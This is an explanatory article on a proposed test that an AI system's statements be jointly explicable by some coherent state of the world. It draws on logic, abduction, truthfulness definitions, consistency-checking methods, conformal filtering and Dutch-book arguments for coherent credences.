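# Requiring AI outputs to be explicable by some coherent state of the world

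## The requirement and the ideas behind it

A proposed test for what AI systems say requires their outputs to be explicable by some coherent state of the world. This means there must be at least one coherent hypothesis about the world under which all of the system's statements would be true. Nobody applying the test has to know which hypothesis is correct.

The requirement has no single founding text. Its notion of consistency comes from logic, and its version for degrees of belief from probability theory. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what it takes for a hypothesis to explain something, and AI researchers have more recently tried to define honesty for machines.

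Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the last train to Leeds leaves tonight, and it answers 23:10. A few messages later, the user asks whether reaching the station at 23:30 would be too late. The chatbot says no, because there is a train to Leeds at 23:42. Either answer could be right on its own, but no timetable has both a last train at 23:10 and a later one at 23:42, so no coherent hypothesis about tonight's trains yields both answers. The pair therefore fails the requirement. A checker can establish this without looking at the real timetable, which is most of the requirement's appeal. The drawback is that a chatbot that repeats 23:10 all evening passes even if the last train leaves at 22:50.

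*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, strictly defines a contradiction within a single response. Both claims must concern the same object or quantity, under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same convention of measurement. It must be impossible for both to be true, and the response must not withdraw either claim or mark it as an alternative. One of its examples is a response that counts six circles in an image and then lists three on the left and four on the right. By these criteria, the two train answers would not contradict each other if the chatbot had added that 23:10 was a mistake, or if the 23:42 ran only tomorrow.

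### What a language model does

Chatbots of this kind run on large language models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines such a model as "a machine that predicts the next token", where a token is a word or part of a word. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) stresses that the model's actual output is a probability distribution over all possible next tokens, given the text so far. The chatbot software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special token that means stop.

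This explains how a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Suppose that after the words "the last train to Leeds leaves at" the model gives 23:10 a probability of 0.6 and 23:42 a probability of 0.25, with the rest spread over other times. (The numbers are invented, and each clock time is treated as one token.) If the software draws at random from this distribution for two separate users, the chance that one gets 23:10 and the other 23:42 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.25, or 30 percent, even though the model has not changed between draws. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) makes a basic distinction between the distribution a model has learned and the particular samples people see. If the software always picked the most probable token instead, both users would get 23:10. Within a single conversation, the model also works from its earlier answer, which should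 make agreement more likely, though nothing in the basic procedure guarantees it.

Before release, developers usually train the raw predictor further on example answers and human ratings. This changes the same weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour) that encode what it learned before. Developers then build the model into a product with instructions, search and other tools. Lin warns against treating next-token prediction as a complete account of such a system. The requirement concerns what the finished system tells people, however it produces the words.

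### States of the world, hypotheses and coherence

A state of the world is a complete way things could be, in which each statement in question is either true or false. A hypothesis is a partial description, put forward to explain something. The hypothesis "The last train leaves at 23:10", for example, is true in many states, which differ in the platform, the driver and the weather. One statement entails another when the second is true in every state in which the first is true. Statements are coherent when they are all true in at least one state compatible with background knowledge.

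*Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), a study of how language models handle circular statements, applies these ideas in its classification rule. The rule considers every way of assigning true or false to the items and keeps the assignments that satisfy a list of conditions. If no assignment satisfies them, the verdict is inconsistent. Otherwise, an item counts as true if it is true in all the remaining assignments, false if it is false in all of them, and underdetermined if it is true in some and false in others.

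The train example illustrates most of these verdicts. If the only condition is that the last train leaves at either 23:10 or 23:42, then "a train leaves after 23:30" is underdetermined. Adding the chatbot's first answer, that the last train leaves at 23:10, makes the statement false. Also adding its second answer, that a train leaves at 23:42, means no assignment satisfies all the conditions.

The clause "at least one exists" in that rule excludes incoherent hypotheses. An incoherent hypothesis is true in no state, so there is no state in which it is true and some other statement is false. By the definition above, it therefore entails every statement, and without the word "coherent" any output would meet the requirement.

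How strict the test is depends on what background knowledge it includes. The meaning of "last" and the order of the hours are enough to rule out the train answers. If the background also included the real timetable, the requirement would become a test of whether the answers about trains are true.

That stricter kind of test is the more familiar one in AI research. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general account of hallucination, the usual word for a model's false or unsupported statements. The evaluator chooses a "reference world", which could be a source document, a database or the historical record, and a policy for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world. In the paper's opening example, a model reads a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes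 lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is wrong if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

Under the requirement, no one has to pick a reference world, because any coherent one will do. This makes the requirement much easier to apply, but it also lets many false answers pass. Another of Liu and colleagues' examples is the answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which in fact went to Jon Fosse. A world in which Murakami won is coherent, so the answer passes unless the checker counts the prize records as background knowledge.

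Recognising incoherence is a separate skill, and language models have differed widely in it. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a test that gave models contradictory descriptions of the positions of objects on a fictional map. A model could either infer the relation between two objects or point out that the descriptions were inconsistent. Over 380 samples, GPT-4o identified the contradiction 15 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58 percent and o4-mini 99 percent. These models are now old, but the spread is still a reason not to assume that a system that writes fluently about a set of facts has checked that they are consistent.

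### Abduction and inference to the best explanation

The word "explicable" also connects the requirement to philosophical work on explanatory reasoning, which philosophers call abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes an older sense of the term, which is about generating hypotheses, from the modern sense, which is about justifying them.

The older sense of "abduction" belongs to Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American philosopher who coined the term. His schema has three steps. Someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be "a matter of course"; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a browser that shows an error. If the Wi-Fi were down, the error would be expected, so perhaps the Wi-Fi is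 down. The conclusion is only a suspicion, which then has to be tested. Peirce held that abduction introduces new ideas, yet A already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* credits this old puzzle to Harry Frankfurt.

The modern sense is called inference to the best explanation (IBE), a name the philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced in 1965. The textbook rule is that, given evidence E and candidate explanations H1 to Hn, one should infer that the candidate which best explains E is true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you come down in the morning to find a plate and cup on the kitchen table, with breadcrumbs, butter, jam and an empty milk carton. You conclude that a housemate got up for a midnight snack and was too tired to clear away. A burglar might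 have stopped to eat, or a housemate might have laid the scene to fool you, but these explanations seem much more contrived.

Unlike deduction, inference to the best explanation (IBE) doesn't guarantee a true conclusion from true premises, so the crumbs don't prove that there was a snack. More evidence can also undo the inference. A forced back door, for example, would make the burglar explanation more plausible. The rule doesn't define "best". Philosophers usually define it using virtues such as simplicity, generality and fit with established theories, but they disagree about whether the best explanation is the most probable or the most illuminating.

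Peter Lipton, who wrote the standard book on IBE, treated the two senses as stages, in which people first produce a limited set of plausible candidates and then choose among them. Salimi and colleagues adopt the same division. They argue that AI research inherited the philosophers' ambiguity, using the same name for studies that ask a model to write an explanation from scratch and studies that ask it to pick one from a list. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes a related split between weak abduction, which generates hypotheses without much commitment, and strong abduction, which infers the best or most probable one.

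The requirement uses these ideas for a different purpose. Someone reasoning by IBE starts from evidence they trust and ends up believing a hypothesis, whereas a checker applying the requirement starts from statements that may be false and looks for a hypothesis that would make them true. Finding one gives the checker no reason to believe it. The checker's standard is also lower than a philosopher's, at least if "follow from" means entailment. "The last train leaves at 23:10" entails itself but explains nothing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly any philosopher of science now thinks entailment is sufficient for explanation.

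### Truthful, honest and calibrated

The distinction between truthfulness and honesty in AI systems goes back to *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021). A system is truthful if, for every statement S, it states S only if S is true. It is honest if it states S only if it believes S, and undeluded if it believes S only if S is true. In the paper's example, a system looks at something in the sky and says "It's a bird". If the thing is a plane that the system takes for a bird, the statement is honest but untruthful. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. A system that has no beliefs and never speaks meets all three definitions, so they are useful only alongside a requirement that the system answer questions.

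Evans and colleagues preferred to set standards for truthfulness, partly because it is unclear what an AI system believes. They also worried that if developers enforced honesty while rewarding a falsehood, a system could satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes honesty from truthfulness, and defines an honest answer as the one that the system's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the system has observed. Under this definition, even a system that knows little can always be honest, though requiring it to be truthful may be too demanding.

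Sources use the word "truthful" differently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have, calls Claude "truthful" when it sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true. *Truthful AI* uses the term "honesty" for this.

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the claims it makes with 70 percent confidence are true. A calibrated system can still be wrong often, as long as its stated confidence is correspondingly low. Evans and colleagues include calibration in a broader ideal of truthfulness, along with not using true statements to mislead people.

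If two statements cannot both be true, at least one is false, so a system that contradicts itself has failed to be truthful. A checker can know this without knowing which statement is false. However, coherence does not guarantee truthfulness, as the Murakami answer shows.

All of these properties need a limit on what counts as a statement. Anthropic applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, in which the speaker claims in its own voice that something is true, and exempts performative ones, such as role-play or a persuasive essay the user has requested. The requirement needs a similar exemption. A chatbot that writes debating speeches for and against a motion has done nothing wrong, even though there may be no state of the world in which both speeches are true.

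### Three choices

The one-sentence requirement leaves three matters open, and the verdict on an output can turn on any of them.

One question is what the hypothesis has to explain. For "the last train leaves at 23:10", it might be the fact asserted, which a hypothesis about the railway would cover. Or it might be the act of asserting it, which could have a quite different explanation, such as an out-of-date timetable in the training data. With people, the two explanations usually go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jonathan Adler's view that the best explanation of an informant's assertion is normally that they believe it, for responsible reasons, and intend the hearer to believe it too. With a chatbot, the two explanations can be completely unrelated. No coherent state of the world could include both of the timetables the chatbot described, but it's easy to explain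 why the chatbot described both, because its software draws tokens at random.

The requirement also has to specify how many statements a single hypothesis must cover. The train answers each pass on their own and fail only when one hypothesis has to cover the whole conversation. If one hypothesis had to cover every context, a checker would compare what the chatbot told thousands of different users, and would catch the conflicting times it gave the two strangers in the sampling example. Evans and colleagues describe an easier way to widen the check, which is to ask follow-up questions and see whether the replies are consistent with the original answer. With a wide scope, answers given in March and in June can differ for good reasons, because timetables change and systems get new information, so the checker has to attach a date to each statement before calling anything a contradiction.

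Finally, versions of the requirement differ in whether any coherent explanation is enough or only the best one will do. The permissive version is easier to apply, since a checker needs to find only one explanation that works, but it would accept a burglar who stopped for toast and jam as an explanation of the kitchen table. The stricter version requires listing rival explanations and ranking them, and there are disputes about how to do the ranking. Suppose the chatbot had been given a published timetable that ended at 23:10, and had said only that there is a train at 23:42. An unadvertised extra service would make the answer true, so the permissive version would accept it. A checker who insisted on the best explanation of all the evidence, including the timetable, would probably conclude that there is no such train.

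## When one state of the world can explain a set of statements

The notation that logicians use for abduction makes the requirement exact. Let T be the background knowledge, O the set of statements a system has made, and H a hypothesis. H explains O if it meets two conditions:

1. T and H are consistent, the logicians' word for coherent.
2. T and H together entail O.

The outputs meet the requirement if at least one such H exists. *Representative Sets in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two conditions to a patient with a high fever. In the paper's T, a weakened immune system leads to a high fever when combined with a bacterial infection, a viral infection or severe environmental stress, and nobody has both infections at once. A weakened immune system plus a bacterial infection explains the fever, but a bacterial infection alone does not, because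 no rule connects it to fever by itself. A weakened immune system plus both infections fails the first condition because T rules out that combination.

The first condition is there because a contradiction entails everything, as the previous section explained. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give the example "p and not p" in their lecture slides, *Explanation and Diagnosis*.

### Three statements about age

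Suppose a chatbot makes these statements about three people:

- Ana is older than Ben.
- Ben is older than Cem.
- Cem is older than Ana.

T contains only two rules about what "older than" means. If one person is older than a second, who is older than a third, then the first is older than the third. Nobody is older than themselves. The table lists every possible order of the three ages except those with ties, which never make more than one of the statements true.

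| Order, oldest first | Ana older than Ben | Ben older than Cem | Cem older than Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cem | true | true | false |
| Ben, Cem, Ana | false | true | true |
| Cem, Ana, Ben | true | false | true |
| Ana, Cem, Ben | true | false | false |
| Ben, Ana, Cem | false | true | false |
| Cem, Ben, Ana | false | false | true |

Every column contains a "true", so each statement passes by itself. Each pair also passes, because both statements are true in one of the first three rows. But no row has "true" in every column, so the three together fail.

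Requiring that each output be explained by some hypothesis is therefore much weaker than requiring that one hypothesis explain all the outputs. Comparing outputs two at a time was enough to show that the train answers conflict, but a set of outputs can pass every such comparison even when no single hypothesis explains them all.

A conflict can be even harder to spot in a larger set. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that for any N of at least 3 there is a set of N(N−1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. They relate the construction to colouring a graph with too few colours. Similarly, if ten guests stayed in a house with nine bedrooms, "these two guests slept in different rooms" could be true of any one pair of guests, but not of all 45 pairs at once. If any one of the 45 claims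 is dropped, the rest can all be true, because the two guests it mentions could have shared a room.

Pairwise checking can also produce false alarms. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) points out that the chance of at least one alarm grows with the number of comparisons. Thirty claims make 435 pairs. If a checker had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each harmless pair, it would raise at least one false alarm about 99 percent of the time.

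### Keeping the hypothesis from repeating the output

The conditions so far allow H to be O itself. Brachman and Levesque's example is "sore elbow" as the explanation of a sore elbow. Allowing this makes the requirement equivalent to a consistency check. If T and O can be true together, then H = O meets both conditions. Conversely, if any H meets both conditions, then by the first there is a state in which T and H are true, and by the second O is also true in that state. So "Ana is older than Ben" counts as explicable just because it could be true.

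Soler-Toscano and Velázquez-Quesada list some extra conditions that the logician Atocha Aliseda proposed for better explanations. One is that H must not entail O on its own, without T. This excludes H = O, but a checker could still satisfy the condition with the hypothesis "if T, then O". That conditional doesn't normally entail O by itself, but it does together with T, and it is consistent with T whenever O is.

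Another of Aliseda's conditions is minimality, which requires that no strictly weaker hypothesis would also work. If H can be anything, this condition always selects "if T, then O", the weakest and least informative hypothesis that works. Minimality more often means making the fewest assumptions from a fixed list. In the fever example, it favours a weakened immune system plus a bacterial infection over the same two plus stress. This makes explanations simpler but doesn't change whether the outputs pass, because if any set of assumptions from a finite list explains them, a minimal set does too.

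The fixed list itself matters more. Brachman and Levesque restrict explanations to an agreed vocabulary, such as diseases or original causes. For statements about ages, a checker could allow only hypotheses about birth years. "Ana's birth year is 1990 and Ben's is 1993" entails that Ana is older than Ben, without repeating it. It also entails things that statement doesn't, such as that Ana turned 18 in 2008, which the chatbot's other statements might contradict.

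But a list can be too coarse. If Ana was born in March 1990 and Ben in October 1990, Ana is older, but no true hypothesis about birth years alone entails that she is. If the list also fixed both birth years at 1990, the checker would reject this true statement.

The checker can also require H to account for evidence. Suppose a register gives Cem's birth year as 1990 and Ana's as 1996, and the chatbot says only that Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cem. If the list contains birth years and the assumption that registers are accurate, no hypothesis explains both the register and the chatbot's statements. If the list contains clerical errors as well as birth years, one hypothesis that explains both is that Ana was born in 1990, Ben in 1993 and Cem in 1996, and a clerk swapped Ana's and Cem's entries. I expect most of the effort in applying the requirement to go into deciding which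 excuses of this kind belong on the list. Without a list, requiring H to account for evidence only means that the evidence and the statements must be consistent with one another.

Some diagnostic systems require only that a diagnosis be consistent with the observations, not that it entail them. Brachman and Levesque compare the two approaches on a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits and gives the wrong answer. A consistency-based diagnosis is a minimal set of broken gates that is compatible with the observed output, assuming the other gates work. One such diagnosis is that only gate b1 is broken. An abductive diagnosis must entail the output, so it also has to specify how a broken gate behaves. When nobody knows how the parts fail, only the consistency-based approach is usable. Likewise, it is the only usable approach for a chatbot's statements on subjects where the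 checker can recognise a contradiction but has no list of possible causes.

### What a failure proves

Any set O of true statements meets the requirement, provided that T is true and H may describe the world in full. Let w be the actual state of the world, and let H be a complete description of w, true in w and in no other state. T and H are both true in w, so they are consistent. Every statement in O is also true in w, which is the only state where H is true, so T and H entail O.

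So if no hypothesis explains O, at least one statement in O is false, as with the two train times. This assumes the checker has read the statements correctly. If there are two people called Ana, for example, the statements may not contradict each other.

If no state of the world can explain a set of statements, we still can't tell which statements are false, or even how many. One statement is false in each of the first three rows of the table, and two are false in each of the last three. Some state of the world can also explain a set that includes a false statement, as the Murakami answer showed.

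He et al. call a group of claims a "minimal unsatisfiable subset" if the claims cannot all be true, but removing any one of them would let the rest all be true. The three age statements form one such group. Each group contains at least one false claim, so the minimum number of false claims is the size of the smallest set that includes a claim from every group. If the chatbot had also given the two contradictory train times from the previous section, it would have made at least two false statements.

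Deleting the fewest claims needed to make the set coherent may remove the wrong ones. Suppose Cem is the oldest, then Ben, then Ana. The only true statement is that Cem is older than Ana, and deleting it leaves two false statements that are consistent with each other. He and his colleagues warn that automatic deletion could suppress valid or minority evidence.

Their own method, QXR, uses a language model to judge whether groups of claims are consistent. It narrows each inconsistency down to a minimal group, then deletes a small set of claims to resolve all the conflicts it has found. They compared this with asking the model once for the largest coherent subset. One test used sets of 24 to 32 claims from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, with two to six contradictions planted in each set. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the single request kept 62 percent of the valid claims and QXR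 kept 96 percent. The share of kept claims that were valid fell slightly, from 99.7 percent with the single request to 97.5 percent with QXR. On another dataset, FEVER, the single request did slightly better with Claude Opus 4.6. The planted contradictions in VitaminC were all between two claims, so the larger gain is weak evidence of how well QXR would find a loop like the one in the ages.

### The cost of checking

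Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million states of the world, and each extra fact doubles the number. Deciding whether any state satisfies a set of logical conditions is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed state quickly, but no known method finds a satisfying state quickly in every case.

Some restricted kinds of statement are much easier to check. Schmidt and colleagues cite a classic result by Thomas Schaefer that identifies them. They include rules of the form "if a and b, then c", conditions that each involve at most two facts, and linear equations over 0 and 1. The statements about ages are also easy. A program can draw an arrow from the older person to the younger for every statement and look for a loop, which is fast even for thousands of people.

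A consistency check that is easy for such a program may be hard for a language model that reads all the statements at once. He and colleagues describe a chain of claims in which each binary value is said to equal the next or differ from it, and the last value is compared with the first. The chain is consistent only if the number of "differs" claims is even, so changing any single claim changes whether the chain is consistent. The claims are linear equations, which an ordinary algorithm solves quickly. He and colleagues cite research in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had difficulty with functions like this, but they caution that it doesn't prove a limit on the models they used as judges.

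Finding an explanation from a fixed list of assumptions is harder still. Eiter and Gottlob (1995) showed in *The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction* that deciding whether one exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which puts it one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of difficulty. A list of 30 possible assumptions has more than a billion combinations. For each combination H, the checker may have to solve one hard problem to show that H is consistent with T, and another to show that O is true in every state where T and H are true. The fixed list keeps the requirement from being trivial, but it also makes the requirement harder to check, since a checker who accepts H = O only has to test consistency.

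These are worst-case results, and a short conversation about trains or ages is far from the worst case. For ordinary text, translating the sentences into logic correctly is probably the bigger problem.

### Requiring each claim to rest on earlier ones

A stricter rule requires support for every claim when the system makes it. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, define a sequence of claims as coherently factual if each one is deducible from the claims before it, the question, and a body of accepted knowledge they call the ground truth. They leave "deducible" undefined because a step obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

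If the question gives birth years of 1990 for Ana, 1993 for Ben and 1996 for Cem, the chatbot's first two statements are deducible and the third is not. If neither the question nor the ground truth includes any information about their ages, even "Ana is older than Ben" fails, though it may well be true. The rule rejects claims that serve as their own explanation, but it also rejects true claims that lack support. As long as the ground truth is true and the deductions are valid, anything that passes is true and so also meets the original requirement.

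Rubin-Toles and colleagues built a filter that removes claims from a model's answer until the rest are probably coherently factual. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate claims, and GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims rely on which.
2. GPT-4 writes five alternative answers to the same question. Claims that rarely appear in them get a high risk score, and one version of the score also takes into account the claims that depend on each claim.
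3. The filter removes every claim whose risk is above a threshold, then removes any claim that has lost something it relied on.
4. Annotated example problems determine the threshold, through a statistical technique called split conformal prediction.

The user chooses an acceptable error rate α. If new problems are exchangeable with the calibration problems, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint distribution, the filtered answer is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α. Under further assumptions, including that the graphs are good enough, the probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration problems. Rubin-Toles and colleagues used 50, which puts the two bounds about two percentage points apart. The guarantee holds on average over problems, not for any particular answer.

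The third step is the main difference from earlier filters, which scored claims independently. In one test problem, a bus has 84 passengers and a 5:9 ratio of men to women. The independent filter deleted the step 5 + 9 = 14 but kept the next one, which divides 84 by 14. The graph-based filter kept both.

On competition problems from the MATH dataset, the graph-based filter reached 90 percent coherent factuality while keeping close to 80 percent of the claims. The share of claims kept matters as much as factuality, since a filter could avoid errors by deleting everything. Rubin-Toles and colleagues then gave the filtered answers back to the model to complete. At α = 0.05, the error rate fell from 28 percent to 10 percent with the graph-based filter, but only to 26 percent with the independent filter.

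The method suits mathematics better than some other kinds of writing. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, because facts about a person's life don't generally follow from one another. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing graphs for long answers.

A later paper, *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026), found that the filter, using its original risk scores, removed up to 60 percent of true claims when set to allow very few errors. In one problem solved by an unusual but valid method, the original filter kept none of the 12 claims, though all were correct, because the alternative answers rarely used that method. A scoring function that learned to combine several signals kept nine. At a target of 97 percent reliability on MATH problems, learned scoring raised the average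 number of claims kept from 0.73 to 1.76, though reliability fell slightly short of the target. The answers averaged 7.3 claims, so even the improved filter deleted most of them.

In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply the threshold while the model is still writing and stop when the estimated risk becomes too high. They report that this improves reasoning accuracy by an average of 18.77 percent over filtering finished answers.

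A related rule covers when a model should answer at all. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, call a model honest if it answers only when the premises entail the answer and abstains otherwise. Given that Ana and Cem are both older than Ben, a model asked whether Ana is older than Cem should say that it can't tell. Under the original requirement, "yes" and "no" would both pass. They tested models on chains of clues about restaurant prices, removing a clue to make some questions unanswerable. Three small open models, with at most about three billion parameters, got almost no answerable questions right once the chain was longer than six steps. Two of them also did poorly on the unanswerable questions at every length.

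### Hedges, fiction and instructions

Much of what a chatbot writes is not a flat statement of fact, so a checker also needs rules for hedged and other non-flat statements. For example, "Cem may be older than Ana" does not commit the chatbot to Cem being older. A reasonable rule is that a "may" statement passes if the possibility it describes holds in at least one state compatible with T and the chatbot's flat statements. Different "may" statements can use different states, so "Cem may be older than Ana" and "Ana may be older than Cem" can both pass. But if the chatbot has said flatly that Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cem, "Cem may be older than Ana" fails.

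A system can easily pass under this rule by hedging, so a checker should also record how often the system hedges. Statements that give a confidence level, such as "70 percent likely", need the probabilistic version of the requirement.

Fiction needs its own background knowledge and its own hypothesis. Rubin-Toles and colleagues similarly let the ground truth depend on context, since a proof that √2 is irrational can't assume that √2 is irrational, though most other proofs can. The checker can read each sentence of a story as if it began "in this story" and keep it apart from the chatbot's claims about the real world. Ana can then be older than Ben in one story and younger in another without conflict. An author may also want an impossible plot or an unreliable narrator, so a contradiction inside a story doesn't show that the chatbot has told the user anything false.

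Instructions are neither true nor false, so no hypothesis entails "seat the children by age". They can still imply factual claims, though. "Give Ana, the oldest, the front seat" implies that Ana is the oldest, and the checker should test that claim with the others. The natural test for the instructions themselves is whether someone could carry them all out. Nobody could follow "Seat Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Cem, and Cem ahead of Ana" in a single row of seats, for the same reason that the three statements about age can't all be true.

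## What coherence means for stated probabilities

In every state of the world it either rains tomorrow or it doesn't, so no single state explains why a chatbot would put the chance of rain at 60 percent. To apply the requirement to such a probability, a checker looks for a probability distribution over states. Stated probabilities, or credences, are coherent if at least one distribution gives every statement the probability that the chatbot gave it. The checker uses the numbers as stated, regardless of what the chatbot believes.

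The mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave this condition a geometric form. Each possible state corresponds to a row of numbers, with 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one, in a fixed order. For "it will rain" and "it will not rain", the only possible rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). He showed that credences are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the possible rows, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Credences of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain are coherent, because they put a weight of 0.6 on the rainy state and 0.4 on the dry one. Credences of 0.6 and 0.55 are not, because they add up to 1.15 and every weighted average of these two rows adds up to 1.

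*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives a short proof that credences are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the rows. If credences are coherent, each statement's probability is the total probability of the states in which it is true. That total is the average of the statement's ones and zeros, weighted by the states' probabilities. Conversely, the weights in any average of the rows form a probability distribution over states, and this distribution gives each statement its stated credence.

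Flat statements are the special case in which every credence is 1. A weighted average of ones and zeros equals 1 only if every state with a positive weight has a 1, so these credences are coherent only if some state makes all the statements true. The three statements about age show how coherence also limits credences below 1. No order of Ana, Ben and Cem makes more than two of the statements true, so coherent credences in the three can't add up to more than 2. A chatbot could coherently give each statement a credence of 0.6 but not 0.7, although it could give 0.7 to any two of them.

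### Betting against incoherent credences

De Finetti's condition also has a version in terms of bets. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in the statement should regard 0.6 as a fair price for the share, whether buying or selling. If someone's credences are 0.6 for rain and 0.55 for no rain, a trader can sell them half a share in rain for 0.3 and half a share in no rain for 0.275, which brings in 0.575. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the trader pays out 0.5 and keeps 0.075 whether or not it rains.

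Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and the word "coherent" to de Finetti's 1937 work. If credences violate the axioms of probability, a trader can always construct a Dutch book against them. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets priced at those credences guarantees a loss.

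The size of the guaranteed profit measures how incoherent the credences are. Doubling every bet would double the profit, so the measure needs a limit on the total stake, normally one share. This is why the trader sold half a share of each kind. Let q₁ to qₙ be the credences, w₁ to wₙ the ones and zeros of a state, and x₁ to xₙ the number of shares the trader buys, with negative numbers for sales. The exploitability of the credences is then

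max over x of [ min over w of Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − qᵢ) ], where Σ|xᵢ| ≤ 1.

Exploitability also equals the distance from the stated credences to the nearest coherent ones, if distance means the largest change to any one number. For (0.6, 0.55), the nearest coherent pair is (0.525, 0.475). Both numbers fall by 0.075, which equals the trader's profit.

One half of this equality, that no set of bets guarantees more than the distance, holds because a guaranteed profit can't exceed an expected one. Under the coherent pair, the trader's expected profit is the sum of each stake times the gap in price, which is at most 0.075 when the stakes total one share and both gaps are 0.075. The other half, that some set of bets always earns the full distance, follows from a minimax theorem. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) finds a set of bets that loses money for the holder of the credences by drawing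 an arrow from a nearby coherent point to the stated credences. In the rain example the arrow is (0.075, 0.075), so the trader should sell equal amounts of both shares.

It's less clear why a possible loss should matter to anyone who isn't betting, as chatbots usually aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person with incoherent credences can refuse to bet, and that reversing the bets would guarantee them a gain. Philosophers have nonetheless used such betting arguments widely, and Bas van Fraassen later used one to argue against inference to the best explanation.

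Predd and colleagues give a reason for coherence that doesn't involve betting. They score a forecast by its squared error, also known as the Brier score. Each statement's penalty is the squared difference between its credence and its truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The penalties are added up, and a lower total is better.

| Forecast (rain, no rain) | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
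|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.55 (incoherent) | 0.4625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.525, 0.475 (coherent) | 0.45125 | 0.55125 |
| 0.9, 0.1 (coherent) | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The second forecast beats the first whether it rains or stays dry. Predd and colleagues prove that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent one has a lower penalty in every state, and that no other forecast beats a coherent one in this way. The result holds for any continuous scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting their real credences. So a checker who finds incoherent credences knows, before anyone has seen the weather, that a better forecast was available. Not every coherent forecast is better, though, since the third does much worse than the first if it stays dry.

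Coherence can also be too strict a requirement. Someone with no idea whether a difficult mathematical statement is true might reasonably give it a credence of 0.5. But if the statement is a theorem, it's true in every state, so the only coherent credence is 1. A checker can avoid penalising this ignorance by leaving the theorem out of the background knowledge, but this weakens the test.

A system can also express ignorance by stating a range. Peter Walley, a statistician, showed that ranges avoid a sure loss if at least one coherent set of credences fits inside them. For example, ranges of 0.4 to 0.7 for rain and 0.35 to 0.55 for no rain avoid a sure loss because they contain 0.525 and 0.475, which sum to 1. As with hedged statements, a system could easily pass this test by making every range very wide.

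### Checking a few statements at a time

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing a language model's credences by how much guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against them. The test needs no answer key. A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, finds the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. If that profit is zero, no other test of coherence can find fault with the same credences. Andrews stresses that coherence isn't enough for good behaviour, since a model's credences and preferences could be coherent and still terrible.

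The linear program can be solved quickly relative to the number of states, but that number can double with each new statement. Deciding whether a set of credences is coherent is NP-complete in general, as is satisfiability, the special case in which every credence is 1.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) deals with this by limiting the trader. A trader at level k can bet on at most k statements at once, and only on statements that a basic rule of inference connects. At level 2, the trader can compare a statement with its negation or a paraphrase. At level 3, the trader can also use conjunctions ("A", "B" and "A and B") and chains such as "older than". Suppose a chatbot gives each of the three age statements a credence of 0.7. A level-2 trader can bet on only two of them and has no guaranteed profit, but a level-3 trader can sell a third of a share in each, collecting 0.7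 and paying out at most two thirds, for a profit of at least 0.033.

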